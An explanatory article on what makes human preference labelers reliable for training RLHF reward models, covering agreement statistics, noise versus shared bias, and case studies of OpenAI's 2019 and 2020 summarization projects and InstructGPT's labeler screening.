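# What makes human preference labelers reliable for training reward models, and whether training matters more than identity

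## How preference labels train a reward model, and how reliability is measured

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models on people's judgments of their outputs. A person, called a labeler, reads two responses to the same prompt and records which one is better. This choice is a preference label. Developers gather thousands of these labels and use them to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single numerical score, high for the kind of response that labelers tend to choose. They then train a chatbot or another model to write responses that earn high scores.

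Labelers have included crowd workers, graduate students and software engineers. Some get an hour's introduction and deliberately loose instructions, while others get long documents full of corner cases. A developer with a fixed budget can spend it on finding better labelers or on training its current ones, and the best split depends on which improves the labels more.

The method was developed because ordinary reinforcement learning requires a designer to write a formula that scores behavior, and nobody knows how to write one for a household robot or a helpful answer. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trace the idea of inferring the goal from comparisons to two independent papers of 2011. They also explain that developers usually train the reward model as a separate step because standard supervised learning techniques apply to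 it, they can test it on its own, and the model it trains can practice on outputs that no person has judged. However, the reward model then applies any errors it learned from its labels to many responses that no labeler saw.

### From one comparison to a score

In *Lecture 2* of his online course on RLHF, Lambert uses the prompt "Explain why the sky is blue in one sentence." Response A attributes the color to Rayleigh scattering, in which air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones. A labeler picks it over Response B, which vaguely mentions light interacting with the atmosphere "and stuff".

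A preference label records that a labeler preferred response A to response B, but not whether A was good. Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his book on the subject, that the model can still learn from a comparison when both responses are wrong. Labelers often mark their choice on a graded scale, either with five points and a tie in the middle or with eight points and no tie, as in Anthropic's early work. Developers commonly reduce this rating to A or B before training, so the final label doesn't show how certain the labeler was.

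To turn choices into scores, developers use a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If the two responses have scores *r*<sub>A</sub> and *r*<sub>B</sub>, the probability that a labeler prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the gap between the scores. A gap of 0 gives a probability of 0.50, a gap of 1 gives 0.73, and a gap of 2.20 gives 0.90. Because the probability depends only on the gap, adding 100 to every score leaves it unchanged, and a single score has no meaning by itself.

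Training starts from the labels and works backward to the scores. For each pair the developer computes a loss, a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labeler's actual choice:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_{\text{chosen}}-r_{\text{rejected}})}}$$

If the untrained model scores the two sky responses equally, the loss is 0.69. The loss falls to 0.13 if A scores 2 points higher than B, and rises to 2.13 if B scores 2 points higher than A. Training adjusts the model to reduce the average loss over all pairs. Each label pushes on the score gap with a strength equal to the probability the model had given to the rejected response, so the strongest push comes from labels to which the model gave a low probability, such as mistakes on easy comparisons.

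If many labelers judge the same pair and a share *p* of them choose A, the average loss is lowest when the model's probability for A equals *p*, which means a score gap of ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). The reward model therefore learns to reproduce the odds with which labelers chose A, whatever produced those odds.

### Where people still supply the labels

In *Lecture 7* of the same course, Lambert says that AI feedback, in which a language model makes the choice instead of a human labeler, has become the default. He estimates that a human preference label costs one to ten dollars or more, and an AI label less than a cent. Some developers collect no new labels at all. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe published in September, takes prompts from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public preference data, but does not train on its human labels and uses an existing open reward model for all the scoring.

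Large AI laboratories still pay people to compare model outputs. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 says that workers on data platforms help improve its models through "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing" (the passage is reproduced by ConductAtlas, a site that catalogs clauses in companies' documents). Business Insider's *Inside the Unseen Operation to Turbocharge Claude Code* (2026) describes contractors with software engineering backgrounds who compare code from two models, under guidelines from the data company Snorkel. Two of them said they were paid $280 for a task that took about an hour. The task also includes writing prompts and reviewing code, but at that price the buyer is clearly paying for who the labeler is.

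AI judges choose differently from people, which is one reason to keep people involved. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) compared the two on long responses with references and found substantially different patterns. In some cases, superficial features such as length or the year of a citation swayed the AI judges. As Lambert reads the literature, early papers claimed AI feedback could replace human labels entirely, while later ones got their best results by sending the hard comparisons to people and the rest to a model. Nobody has worked out the right balance across domains. Outside checking is also difficult because, Lambert writes, no open model as of 2026 comes with fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it. Much of the detailed public evidence on labelers therefore comes from older projects and small experiments.

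Lambert's chapter also lists biases that are common in human preference data, including a preference for longer responses, undue weight on how a response begins, and approval of flattery. He repeats a rule of thumb from early debates over AI feedback that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels have little noise but a lot of bias. That may be fair as a comparison, but it understates the bias in human labels. Noise and bias also affect a reward model very differently.

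### Random error and shared bias

Suppose that careful labelers would prefer response A to response B 90% of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of 2.20. Now let 20% of the labels flip at random, through misclicks or skimming. A wins when a labeler prefers it and the label survives, or when a labeler prefers B and the label flips:

$$0.90 \times 0.80 + 0.10 \times 0.20 = 0.74$$

The reward model learns a gap of ln(0.74/0.26), or about 1.05, between A and B. This is less than half the gap it would learn without flipped labels, but it still ranks A above B. The ranking stays correct as long as fewer than half of the labels are flipped, and extra labels help because random errors on the same pair tend to cancel.

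Shared bias is another matter. Take a pair in which the shorter response is better by a gap of 0.5, so that labelers judging on the merits would choose it 62% of the time. Let every labeler add, without noticing, a bonus of 1.0 to whichever response is longer. The longer response now leads by 0.5, labelers choose it 62% of the time, and the reward model learns the wrong order. More labelers only settle the mistake more firmly:

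| Probability that the better response wins | One label | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of labels flipped at random | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Common bonus of 1.0 for length | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.28 |

Checking whether labelers agree would not catch this bias. Without the length bonus, two labelers who choose independently pick the same response with probability 0.62² + 0.38², or about 53%. The bonus swaps the two probabilities, which reverses the ranking but leaves the agreement rate unchanged.

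A bias toward longer responses can even raise agreement between labelers. If the longer response is better by 0.5, the length bonus widens the gap to 1.5, and agreement rises from 53% to 70%. In a dataset where the longer response is better in half the pairs and the shorter one is better in the other half, by the same 0.5, biased labelers would agree about 62% of the time and unbiased labelers 53%, so selecting labelers by agreement alone would favor the biased group.

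A bonus of this size reverses the ranking only when the true gap is smaller than the bonus. A shorter response that was better by 1.5 would still come out ahead by 0.5. But two responses sampled from the same model are often close in quality.

Different kinds of labeling error are hard to tell apart in real data. *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (2023), a survey of labeling for toxic online comments, describes misclicks and carelessness as easy to model statistically but hard to distinguish from other reasons labelers disagree.

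### Agreement rate, kappa and alpha

The simplest measure of reliability is the agreement rate, the share of items on which two people give the same label. It can overstate reliability because people also agree by guessing. Two labelers who toss coins will agree, on average, on half of all two-way choices.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With observed agreement *p*<sub>o</sub> and the agreement *p*<sub>e</sub> that one would expect if each labeler kept to the same overall mix of labels but assigned them at random,

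$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. When both labelers choose each side half the time, expected agreement is 0.50, so an agreement rate of 77% gives a kappa of (0.77 − 0.50)/0.50, or 0.54. If 90% of each labeler's labels fall in one class, expected agreement rises to 0.90² + 0.10² = 0.82, and a higher agreement rate of 85% gives a kappa of only about 0.17. This low kappa reflects how rarely the labelers agree on the rare class. In 100 such items, each labeler uses it ten times, but they use it on the same item only two or three times.

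For preference labels, kappa depends on how the analyst defines the classes. If the interface shuffles which response appears on the left, the classes "left" and "right" will be nearly balanced. If the analyst codes the same choices as "newer model" and "older model", and labelers nearly always prefer the newer one, expected agreement is high and kappa can be low. Kappas from two projects with different mixes of labels are not directly comparable.

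Krippendorff's alpha works from disagreement instead:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where *D*<sub>o</sub> is the disagreement observed and *D*<sub>e</sub> the disagreement expected by chance. It accommodates any number of labelers and missing labels, and on a graded scale it can treat a near miss as less serious than a flat contradiction. For plain categories with no missing labels it stays close to Fleiss' kappa, a relative of Cohen's for more than two labelers. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), which concerns arguments with unstated premises, explains that alpha then differs only by a correction for small samples. With ten balanced two-way choices and eight agreements between two labelers, kappa is 0.60 and alpha 0.62. With a hundred choices and eighty agreements, both round to 0.60.

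The same preference labels can look more or less reliable depending on the statistic used. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025), 33 labelers from a graduate computer science course judged 720 pairs from Anthropic's data, with two labelers per pair and "no preference" as an option. The two labelers gave the same answer on 59% of pairs, or 81% if "no preference" is counted as compatible with either side. Weighted kappa, which penalizes opposite choices more than smaller disagreements, was 0.40, as was alpha.

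Dsouza and Kovatchev then dropped the 13% of pairs on which the two labelers were furthest apart, and kappa rose to 0.64. They consider the filtered set high quality. It may be, but the higher kappa doesn't show this, because removing disagreements raises agreement regardless of label quality.

### Reliability and validity

Everything in the previous section measures reliability, which is how often another labeler, or the same labeler on another day, would make the same judgment. Validity is how well the judgment measures what the project was meant to measure.

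Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, borrow from psychology and survey research to put both ideas in one equation. The label that labeler *i* gives to item *j* on occasion *t* is

$$Y_{ijt} = \mu_j + \beta_j + \rho_i + \sigma_{ijt}$$

The four terms are the true label, error that comes from an ambiguous or difficult item, the labeler's own stable tendency, and momentary error from tiredness or distraction. To illustrate the second term, Chew and colleagues describe two labelers who must mark a claim as true, false or unverifiable. The claim, that a recent study proves coffee cures depression, is false, but both labelers can mark it "unverifiable" and do so again on a second occasion. They would then agree perfectly with each other and with their own earlier labels, even though every label was wrong.

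The first term cannot be separated from the second using only the labels, because every labeler's answer contains their sum. The length bonus would be hidden in that sum too. To find it, the project needs information from outside the labels, such as a math problem with a known answer or a reference judgment made with a slower, better method.

Many preference labels have no obvious outside standard to be checked against. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should settle whether labels measure what they are meant to before deciding how to combine them. It notes that a labeler who always reads "helpful" as "informative" can be consistent while judging the wrong quality. Lambert's *Lecture 8* lists as an open question whether labelers follow their instructions or their own values. What counts as an error depends on the developer's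 aim. A developer who wants its written standard applied should treat a labeler's private taste as error, and training that removes it as a gain. If the aim is to learn what the public prefers, the same training may erase what the developer wanted to measure. Agreement among labelers would rise in both cases.

### Training, calibration, screening and identity

Projects have three ways of getting better labels from people, and often use all of them at once. Screening means choosing labelers by a test before they start work. It changes who is in the pool and leaves each person's judgment as it was. Training teaches people the task, through instructions, examples, practice and feedback. Calibration compares labelers' judgments with a reference set and corrects the differences, at the start or as the work goes on. (The word has another sense in machine learning, concerning whether stated probabilities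 match actual frequencies, which is unrelated.)

In commercial practice, the effects of training, instructions and labeler selection are hard to separate. Lambert describes a typical contract with a data vendor as six weeks of weekly batches, worth around $500,000, in which the buyer and vendor agree on detailed instructions beforehand and spend the first weeks on calibration. Buyers expect to discard more of the early batches than of the later ones. If the labels are better in week five, the labelers may have learned the task, the buyer may have rewritten the instructions, or the vendor may have dropped its weakest labelers. The buyer has little reason to care which of these happened, but anyone studying whether training works needs to know.

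Training does not always aim to make labelers agree. Dsouza and Kovatchev gave all their labelers a one-hour interactive session but kept the instructions generic and left "quality" undefined because they wanted personal interpretations. Their kappa of 0.40 is therefore a poor guide to how much agreement an hour of training toward a common standard would produce.

"Identity" also needs dividing, into demographic background, values and subject expertise. Demographic background includes age, sex, ethnicity and country. Values are what a person thinks good or bad, including political and moral commitments, and two people with the same demographic profile can hold opposite ones. Subject expertise is knowledge of the topic, such as medicine or programming. A nurse may spot a wrong dosage because of her expertise, but that expertise isn't the source of her view on whether a response moralizes too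 much. The labeler term in Chew and colleagues' equation combines values and expertise with conscientiousness and a lack of sufficient training, which is reasonable for a general theory of error but doesn't help in deciding whom to hire.

Expertise is hard to classify as either identity or training, since people mostly acquire it by being taught. A workable distinction is to count what a labeler brings to the project as expertise and what the project itself teaches as training.

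### What a fair test would vary

In a fair test of whether training matters more than identity, researchers would first measure labelers' demographics, values and expertise separately, then randomly assign members of each group to receive training or not. Random assignment matters because people who volunteer for training, or finish it, are probably more careful to begin with. Researchers cannot assign identity at random, so they would also have to check for correlated traits, such as age and education.

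Prompts, responses, interface, pay and time per item would have to be the same for everyone, and any screening would have to come before the assignment. Holding the task format fixed matters because format can affect which items labelers disagree about. Dsouza and Kovatchev had the same labelers judge the same responses twice, once in pairs and once singly on a five-point scale. The items that provoked strong disagreement mostly differed between the two formats, with an overlap of 0.25, where 1 means identical sets. If different people had worked in each format, a researcher could easily have attributed the change to the people. Their design is a good model for isolating one factor, but it could not settle whether training matters more than identity, because all the labelers came from one course and were given the same session.

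The outcomes should include agreement, accuracy against an outside reference, and ideally the performance of reward models trained on equal numbers of labels from each group. Who wrote the reference labels can decide the result in advance. If the people who wrote the training also wrote the reference labels, trained labelers will score well partly because they have learned to imitate those people. If subject experts wrote them, the experts among the labelers start with an advantage.

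Even then, the comparison would hold only for the amount of training and the identity differences tested. Comparing an hour of instruction with a lifelong difference in politics could give a different result from comparing six weeks of corrected practice with a modest difference in age. Researchers who report that training matters more or less than identity therefore need to state how much training and which part of identity they compared.

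## OpenAI's summary labelers in 2019 and 2020

OpenAI ran two early RLHF projects in which labelers compared short summaries of Reddit posts, like the "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read") summaries that people often add to their own long posts. Six researchers worked on both projects. Between the two, they changed how they found, taught and supervised labelers, and the labelers' agreement with them rose sharply. The task, the company and much of the research team stayed the same, but OpenAI didn't assign labelers at random to the old or new system, so the comparison falls well short of a fair test of training.

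### Fast turnaround in 2019

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained OpenAI's GPT-2 to summarize. Labelers saw a post with four summaries and picked the best one. The researchers collected up to 60,000 of these labels "online", meaning that labelers judged the model's newest summaries while it was still in training. The researchers retrained the reward model 19 times during this process, so they needed labels quickly.

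Scale AI, a data-labeling company, supplied the labelers and ran quality control. It first taught the task to a small group of trusted labelers, using short written instructions. It then collected benchmark items that several of them agreed on, mixed these into its freelancers' work, and removed freelancers who did badly on them. The researchers gave Scale about 100 example comparisons, and Scale sometimes checked quality against a few more labels from the researchers.

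Freelancers therefore passed mainly by agreeing with the trusted labelers. If the trusted labelers shared a mistaken idea of quality, the test would favor freelancers who shared it. The benchmark items came from the original GPT-2, while the real items increasingly came from the model being trained, so the test was poorly suited to catching problems that grew during training. Because of the fast turnaround, the reward model had sometimes trained on a poor worker's labels before Scale identified the worker.

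Afterward, two of the researchers labeled 100 items that five labelers had also judged. On Reddit summaries, a researcher and a labeler made the same choice 38% of the time, against 25% for random guessing. Two researchers agreed 61% of the time, and two labelers 46%. (The paper's main text gives 46% as the agreement between researchers and labelers, but its detailed table assigns that figure to pairs of labelers.)

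On summaries, labelers agreed with each other more often than with researchers, which suggests that they shared a standard the researchers did not hold. If they had only been careless, they should have agreed with each other less than with a careful researcher, because both labelers in a pair would have made random errors. Agreement followed that order on another of the paper's tasks, choosing the most cheerful continuation of a story, where two labelers agreed 38% of the time and a researcher and a labeler agreed 44% of the time. The eight-point gap on summaries has a standard error of about five points, so it is weak evidence alone, but the trained model's behavior supported the same conclusion.

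### How the model learned to copy

The model learned to copy whole sentences from the post, and did so 71% of the time. Labelers preferred its summaries to the human-written ones for 96% of posts. They also preferred the first three sentences of the post to the human-written summary for 97% of posts.

OpenAI instructed labelers to mark down summaries containing information that was not in the post, but did not mention copying. Before any training on labels, GPT-2 sometimes copied from the post, and these summaries were accurate. Labelers picked them, the reward model learned to score them highly, and reinforcement learning made copying the norm. Copying made the model more truthful. When the researchers checked 30 summaries from each version, 26 from the trained model were accurate, compared with 6 from the original.

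Ziegler and colleagues thought this could explain the copying, but not why labelers rejected nearly all the human-written summaries. They suspected that some labelers were mainly checking whether a summary was copied, a very quick way to confirm that it is accurate. They concluded that data quality had limited their results and that online collection had made the problem worse, because they failed to detect the shortcut in time. OpenAI's blog post *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) reported that the model had matched the labelers' preferences, which "did not always match our own".

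"Data quality" covers two problems here. Some labelers probably took a shortcut, which more careful labelers would have avoided. But a conscientious labeler following the same instructions could also have chosen the copied summary, and fixing that required better instructions.

### The 2020 procedure

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) wanted summaries that they themselves would judge good, and hired labelers because they could not do enough comparisons on their own. The researchers therefore trained labelers to apply the researchers' standard. They add that researchers' labels are probably the wrong gold standard for tasks where people disagree about how a model should behave.

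OpenAI's researchers began by comparing many summaries themselves. They then hired a few labelers to do the same and talked through the disagreements before drafting instructions for a larger group. The instructions listed six qualities in rough order of importance, starting with whether the summary captured the essence of the post and ending with whether it matched the post's style. Labelers were to learn the trade-offs between these qualities "through practice and feedback".

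New labelers started with paid practice on a shared set of comparisons. For some of these comparisons, they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept the labelers who met minimum standards for speed and for agreement with the researchers.

In the main work, labelers first read the summaries without the post and wrote down what they thought each one meant. These notes, which Stiennon and colleagues call "naive interpretations", reveal ambiguities that a labeler who already knows the story might miss. The labelers then compared the summaries and recorded their choice on a nine-point confidence scale.

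Each labeler got about 10–20% of their questions from a shared pool. The researchers used these to measure agreement and to show labelers where they had differed from others. They also sometimes labeled comparisons themselves, answered questions in a chat room, held office hours, made occasional video calls to individual labelers, and fired the weakest performers. Sending out work in large batches gave them time to do this. Collecting the training set took thousands of labeler hours and a good deal of researcher time.

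They also watched for drift, a gradual change in the standard that labelers apply. Most batches included some comparisons between human-written summaries and summaries from a supervised baseline, a model trained only to imitate the human-written ones. If labelers began to favor one kind of summary more often than before, their standard had probably changed. The rate at which they preferred each kind stayed roughly constant, within noise.

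This check is easy and sensible, but it covers only one kind of comparison. The rate would not change if a shift affected both kinds of summary equally, and it might not change if labelers began to judge the more unusual summaries produced by reinforcement learning differently.

### Both years on one scale

In 2020, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Guessing would have produced 50% agreement in 2020 and 25% in 2019, so the last column below corrects for chance as kappa does. The margins are one standard error.

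| Pair of judges | Options | Agreement | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019: researcher and labeler | 4 | 38% ± 5 | 0.17 ± 0.07 |
| 2019: two labelers | 4 | 46% ± 2 | 0.28 ± 0.03 |
| 2019: two researchers | 4 | 61% ± 5 | 0.48 ± 0.07 |
| 2020: researcher and labeler | 2 | 77% ± 2 | 0.54 ± 0.04 |
| 2020: two researchers | 2 | 73% ± 4 | 0.46 ± 0.08 |

Corrected agreement between researchers and labelers rose by 0.37, nearly five times the standard error of the difference, so chance is an unlikely explanation. By 2020, labelers agreed with researchers about as well as researchers agreed with one another. Agreement between labelers and researchers was 0.08 higher, but the standard error of that gap was 0.09.

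The correction does not make the two formats fully comparable. Suppose two people both recognize the same two summaries out of four as weak, and otherwise choose at random. When they pick the best of the four, they agree 50% of the time, or 0.33 after correction. When they compare the same summaries in pairs, they agree 83% of the time on average, or 0.67 after correction, because four of the six possible pairs set a weak summary against a good one. Switching to pairs can therefore double corrected agreement even when the labelers' judgment is unchanged.

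However, if the format alone had caused the rise, the researchers' agreement with each other should have risen too, but it stayed about the same. Their figures are a rough control for task difficulty and the best reason to think that labelers had moved closer to the researchers.

The 77% figure also slightly overstates agreement in the 2020 project. It comes from comparisons between two summaries by the same supervised model, where the researchers had labeled the most data, and it leaves out cases in which either person was indifferent. Stiennon and colleagues estimate average agreement across the reward model's training data at 73%, or 0.46 after correction, which is still far above the 2019 figure. Rates ranged from about 65% for the least proficient labelers on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest.

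The labelers' attitude to copied text had also changed, at least for Reddit posts, where summaries made of extracted sentences did poorly in the 2020 human evaluations. On news articles, though, the 2020 labelers still preferred the article's first three sentences to the reference summary, as the 2019 labelers had. The researchers suspected an error and examined 143 of these ratings. In 20 of them, labelers had scored the opening sentences at least three points higher than the reference summary on a seven-point scale. Of those 20 reference summaries, 13 left out a key point and 10 included information that was not in the article, so the researchers decided that the labelers had been reasonable. The 2019 labelers probably also preferred copied news text partly because the reference summaries were poor.

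### Why training cannot take all the credit

Training improved between 2019 and 2020, but so did most other things that could affect agreement:

- **Selection.** Both projects removed weak labelers, but in 2020 the test was agreement with the researchers themselves. If half of a group would match researchers 65% of the time and the other half 80%, dismissing the weaker half raises the average from 72.5% to 80% even if nobody learns anything.
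- **Labor sources.** The 2020 labelers came from the freelancing platform Upwork and from two labeling companies, Scale and Lionbridge. In an optional survey of 21 of them, 45% gave their nationality as American and 30% as Filipino, and about 85% had at least an undergraduate degree. Without a matching survey of the 2019 freelancers, nobody can tell whether the labelers' backgrounds had changed.
- **Pay.** OpenAI paid the 2020 labelers by the hour, however many comparisons they completed. Rushing earned them nothing extra, though they still had to meet the minimum speed.
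- **Task format.** Labelers compared two summaries instead of four, after writing their naive interpretations. The instructions were also longer and more specific.
- **Batching.** The researchers could look at a batch of labels before training on it, and correct labelers before sending the next one.
- **The summaries.** They came from different models and were shorter, with a limit of 48 tokens (word fragments), compared with 75 in 2019.

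Several of these changes also depend on each other. Feedback is more useful to labelers who have time to read it, and hourly pay gives them that time. Even if researchers could measure the effects of these changes perfectly, they might find that the training worked only in combination with the other changes.

OpenAI could have isolated part of the training effect with little extra work. It could have had applicants judge one set of comparisons before practice and a similar set afterward, and counted everyone's results whether or not they passed. Giving a random half of the applicants the researchers' explanations would have shown what the explanations added. But OpenAI wanted good labels and had little reason to withhold feedback from half of its labelers.

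The team's next project doesn't separate the causes either. For *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained labelers in a similar way, again paid them by the hour, and used many of the same people. Labelers often received detailed comments on their work from a second labeler. When labelers read whole books and then rated model-written summaries of them, they agreed nearly 80% of the time on which summaries were better. The extra feedback may have helped, but these labelers were also experienced, and the summaries came from models of varying ability, which tends to make comparisons easier. Agreement fell when labelers worked from less coherent text.

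### Does discussion improve judgment?

Agreement in the 2020 project was highest among researchers who had discussed the comparisons, at about 95%. This compares with about 65% among researchers on the most difficult comparisons and about 80% on the easiest. Discussion may have improved their judgments, or it may only have made them conform.

In one of the project's own examples, a woman writes that she is anxious about shopping for a wedding dress because her mother left when she was 14 and she may break down in front of her future mother-in-law. Four labelers chose Summary A, which says she has doubts about trying on dresses, though she never quite says so. Three chose Summary B, which accurately says that she expects to cry and offend her mother-in-law but leaves out most of the post.

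A labeler who had overlooked the mistake in A could improve their judgment by learning about it from a colleague and checking it against the post. But rereading the post would not settle whether a small inaccuracy is worse than a large omission, so labelers who agree on that have adopted a convention. The 2020 instructions supplied one when they put capturing the essence above accuracy, but three of the seven labelers still chose B.

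A shared convention is useful if the developer wants a single standard applied, but less so if the group has simply given in to its most senior or most confident member. The 95% figure fits all of these explanations. A better test would have two groups discuss the same comparisons separately. If each group reached 95% agreement internally, but agreement between the groups was no higher than it had been between individuals before discussion, then discussion would have produced little but conformity. Researchers could also check whether people who have taken part in discussions agree more on new comparisons they judge alone, since most preference labels are made by people working alone.

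### What a majority of three adds

Another way to improve labels is to collect several for each comparison and take the majority. On a part of the training data where enough labelers had judged the same comparisons, Stiennon and colleagues found that a majority of three raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. This is less than simple probability suggests. If researchers were always right and labelers made independent errors, the majority would be right whenever two or three of the labelers were:

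$$0.72^3 + 3 \times 0.72^2 \times 0.28 \approx 0.81$$

Most of the gap probably comes from treating the researchers as perfect. They agreed with each other only 73% of the time. If each of them independently picks the better summary with the same probability *q*, then *q*² + (1 − *q*)² = 0.73, and *q* is about 83.9%. Flawless labels would therefore match a researcher only 83.9% of the time. A labeler who matches a researcher 72% of the time would pick the better summary about 82.4% of the time. A majority of three such labelers would pick it about 91.8% of the time and match a researcher about 78% of the time, close to the 77% observed. The calculation is rough, since the 72% and 73% come from different sets of comparisons.

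Labelers' errors are also unlikely to be fully independent, because some comparisons are harder than others. Voting doesn't help when labelers are only guessing. If labelers matched the reference 94% of the time on half the comparisons and 50% on the other half, their average would again be 72%, but a majority of three would reach only 74%. Voting makes the result worse on comparisons where most labelers lean the wrong way, as can happen when they share a preference for longer summaries.

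When labelers compared summaries from one supervised model, taking the majority label from at least three of them raised agreement with researchers from 77.7% to 84.4%, with a standard error of 3.3 points. The majority label matched a researcher's choice more often than another researcher's choice did, which suggests that much of the disagreement among researchers was random.

Even so, the project usually collected one label per comparison to cover more comparisons. With the same number of labels, collecting three per comparison would have covered only a third as many. Stiennon and colleagues found that doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points. By that estimate, cutting the number to a third would lower accuracy by about 1.7 points, and the cleaner labels would have to raise it by at least that much to make up the difference.

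### Removing doubtful labels did not help

The number of labels also mattered when the researchers tried filtering their data. They used each labeler's confidence ratings to identify the choices least likely to match the researchers' own. These labels were less useful for training than the confident ones, but the reward model was more accurate when they were included. Leaving out workers with lower agreement rates did not help either.

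This makes sense if most of the errors in the doubtful labels were random, since dropping such labels throws away information. Low confidence often means that two summaries are close in quality, and a model that never trains on close pairs will have trouble learning how small the gap is. The project had also already screened its labelers and fired the weakest, so filtering could only remove workers who had passed both checks. Filtering might have helped more with the 2019 data, but only if it tested labelers against the researchers' own labels. Removing the freelancers who agreed least with other labelers could have discarded some who were not rewarding copied text.

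## Screened and unscreened labelers in InstructGPT and Anthropic's 2022 data

In its 2020 summarization project, OpenAI both selected and trained its labelers, which makes the effects of selection and training hard to separate. The project behind InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, makes it possible to partly separate them, because OpenAI also hired a second group of labelers who never took the main team's screening test. At about the same time, Anthropic collected preference labels for a chatbot without screening labelers for their judgment.

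### OpenAI's screening test

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe a main team of about 40 contractors, whom OpenAI hired on Upwork and through Scale AI. Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, who asked for stories, ideas, rewritten text and much else, and some prompts touched on sensitive or controversial subjects. OpenAI wanted labelers who would notice potentially harmful responses and who were alert to the preferences of different demographic groups. Its test had four parts:

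1. Candidates marked which prompts and responses were sensitive, meaning likely to arouse strong negative feelings. Researchers had marked the same texts and measured how often each candidate agreed with them.
2. Candidates ranked several responses to a customer's prompt by overall quality, and the researchers compared these rankings with their own.
3. Candidates wrote responses to a few sensitive prompts that called for nuance. Researchers scored each response from 1 to 7 and averaged the scores.
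4. Candidates listed the topics and cultural groups for which they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech. OpenAI could not legally hire people by demographic group, so it used these answers to build a team that covered many areas between them.

The researchers set soft cutoffs of roughly 75% agreement on flagging and on comparisons, and an average score of 6 for the written responses. They made the final choice subjectively, from anonymized results.

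Luck affects who passes a short test with a cutoff. Suppose the ranking part contained 50 comparisons and passing required matching the researchers on 38. A candidate who would match them 70% of the time in the long run would pass 22% of the time, and one who would match them 80% of the time would fail 19% of the time. Combining four parts makes such mistakes less likely, but a single test is still weaker evidence of a labeler's reliability than weeks of checked work.

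OpenAI then trained the main team through an onboarding process, much as it had in 2020. The researchers wrote detailed instructions for each task, revised them as problems came up, and answered questions in a shared chat room. They kept the team small to stay in close contact with it. For each prompt, a labeler scored four to nine responses individually and then ranked them, which produced 6 to 36 pairs for the reward model. To save money, OpenAI usually had only one labeler judge each comparison.

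The researchers' own standard therefore influenced the data through the test, the instructions and the chat room. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that they were aligning the model to their own preferences as well as the labelers'.

### The group that skipped the test

OpenAI hired the second group from the same vendors but used none of its labels for training, to test whether people who had not shaped InstructGPT would also like its responses. The second group preferred them to GPT-3's at about the same rate as the main team did.

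Labelers on the main team agreed with each other 72.6 ± 1.5% of the time, compared with 77.3 ± 1.3% in the unscreened group. The screening test doesn't appear to have raised agreement and may have lowered it. The difference of 4.7 points is more than twice its combined margin of 2.0, so chance probably doesn't explain it. The true margins could be wider, though, if the researchers treated all the pairs from one ranking as independent.

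Whether screening explains anything here depends on the instructions each group had, which the paper does not make clear. According to its appendix, labelers prioritized helpfulness when they produced training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations of the models. The evaluation instructions made an exception for a much more helpful response that was only slightly less truthful or harmless, unless the subject was high-stakes, such as medical advice.

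Ouyang and colleagues do not say which version the unscreened group received, or whether its members had the onboarding and the chat room, but they do say that all labelers used the same interface. In a checklist attached to the published paper, they explain that they included only excerpts of the instructions because the full text was very long.

The unscreened group most likely used the evaluation instructions, since its job was to judge finished models. If the main team's 72.6% comes from training data, the two groups were judging responses by different criteria. Given a request for help with a scam, a labeler who puts helpfulness first should choose the response that complies, while one who puts harmlessness first should choose the refusal. Labelers could agree closely under either rule, but there is no reason to expect the same agreement rate under both.

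### Other explanations for the higher agreement

The unscreened group may also have had easier items. Most training comparisons were between responses from supervised models, which were probably close in quality. The evaluations included GPT-3, whose responses lost to those of the largest InstructGPT model 85% of the time. A small difference in difficulty would be enough to explain the difference in agreement. If every pair had the same score gap under the Bradley–Terry model, 72.6% agreement would correspond to a gap of 1.63, and 77.3% to a gap of 1.90. Ties may also have affected the rates, because the interface encouraged labelers to mark responses of similar quality as tied, and Ouyang and colleagues don't explain how they counted ties.

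Or the two groups may have been similar from the start. They came from the same vendors, and Scale AI had run its own quality control for OpenAI in 2019. Ouyang and colleagues don't say how many candidates failed when describing the selection. If most passed, the test would have changed the team very little.

If both groups did share the same detailed instructions, those instructions may account for most of their agreement, which would support the case for training. But instructions can also make labelers agree on a mistake. OpenAI told its labelers to reward responses that admitted uncertainty, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this is partly why InstructGPT hedged too much. For example, when asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball directly at a pumpkin, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately. Labelers who followed the instruction would have agreed with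 each other more and made the hedging worse.

Three of the test's four parts concerned sensitive content, but labelers marked only about 7% of the reward model's training prompts as sensitive. If screening had raised agreement on those prompts by 20 points, the overall agreement rate would have risen by only 1.4 points. The fourth part may have lowered agreement, because a team chosen to cover many cultural groups could reasonably disagree more.

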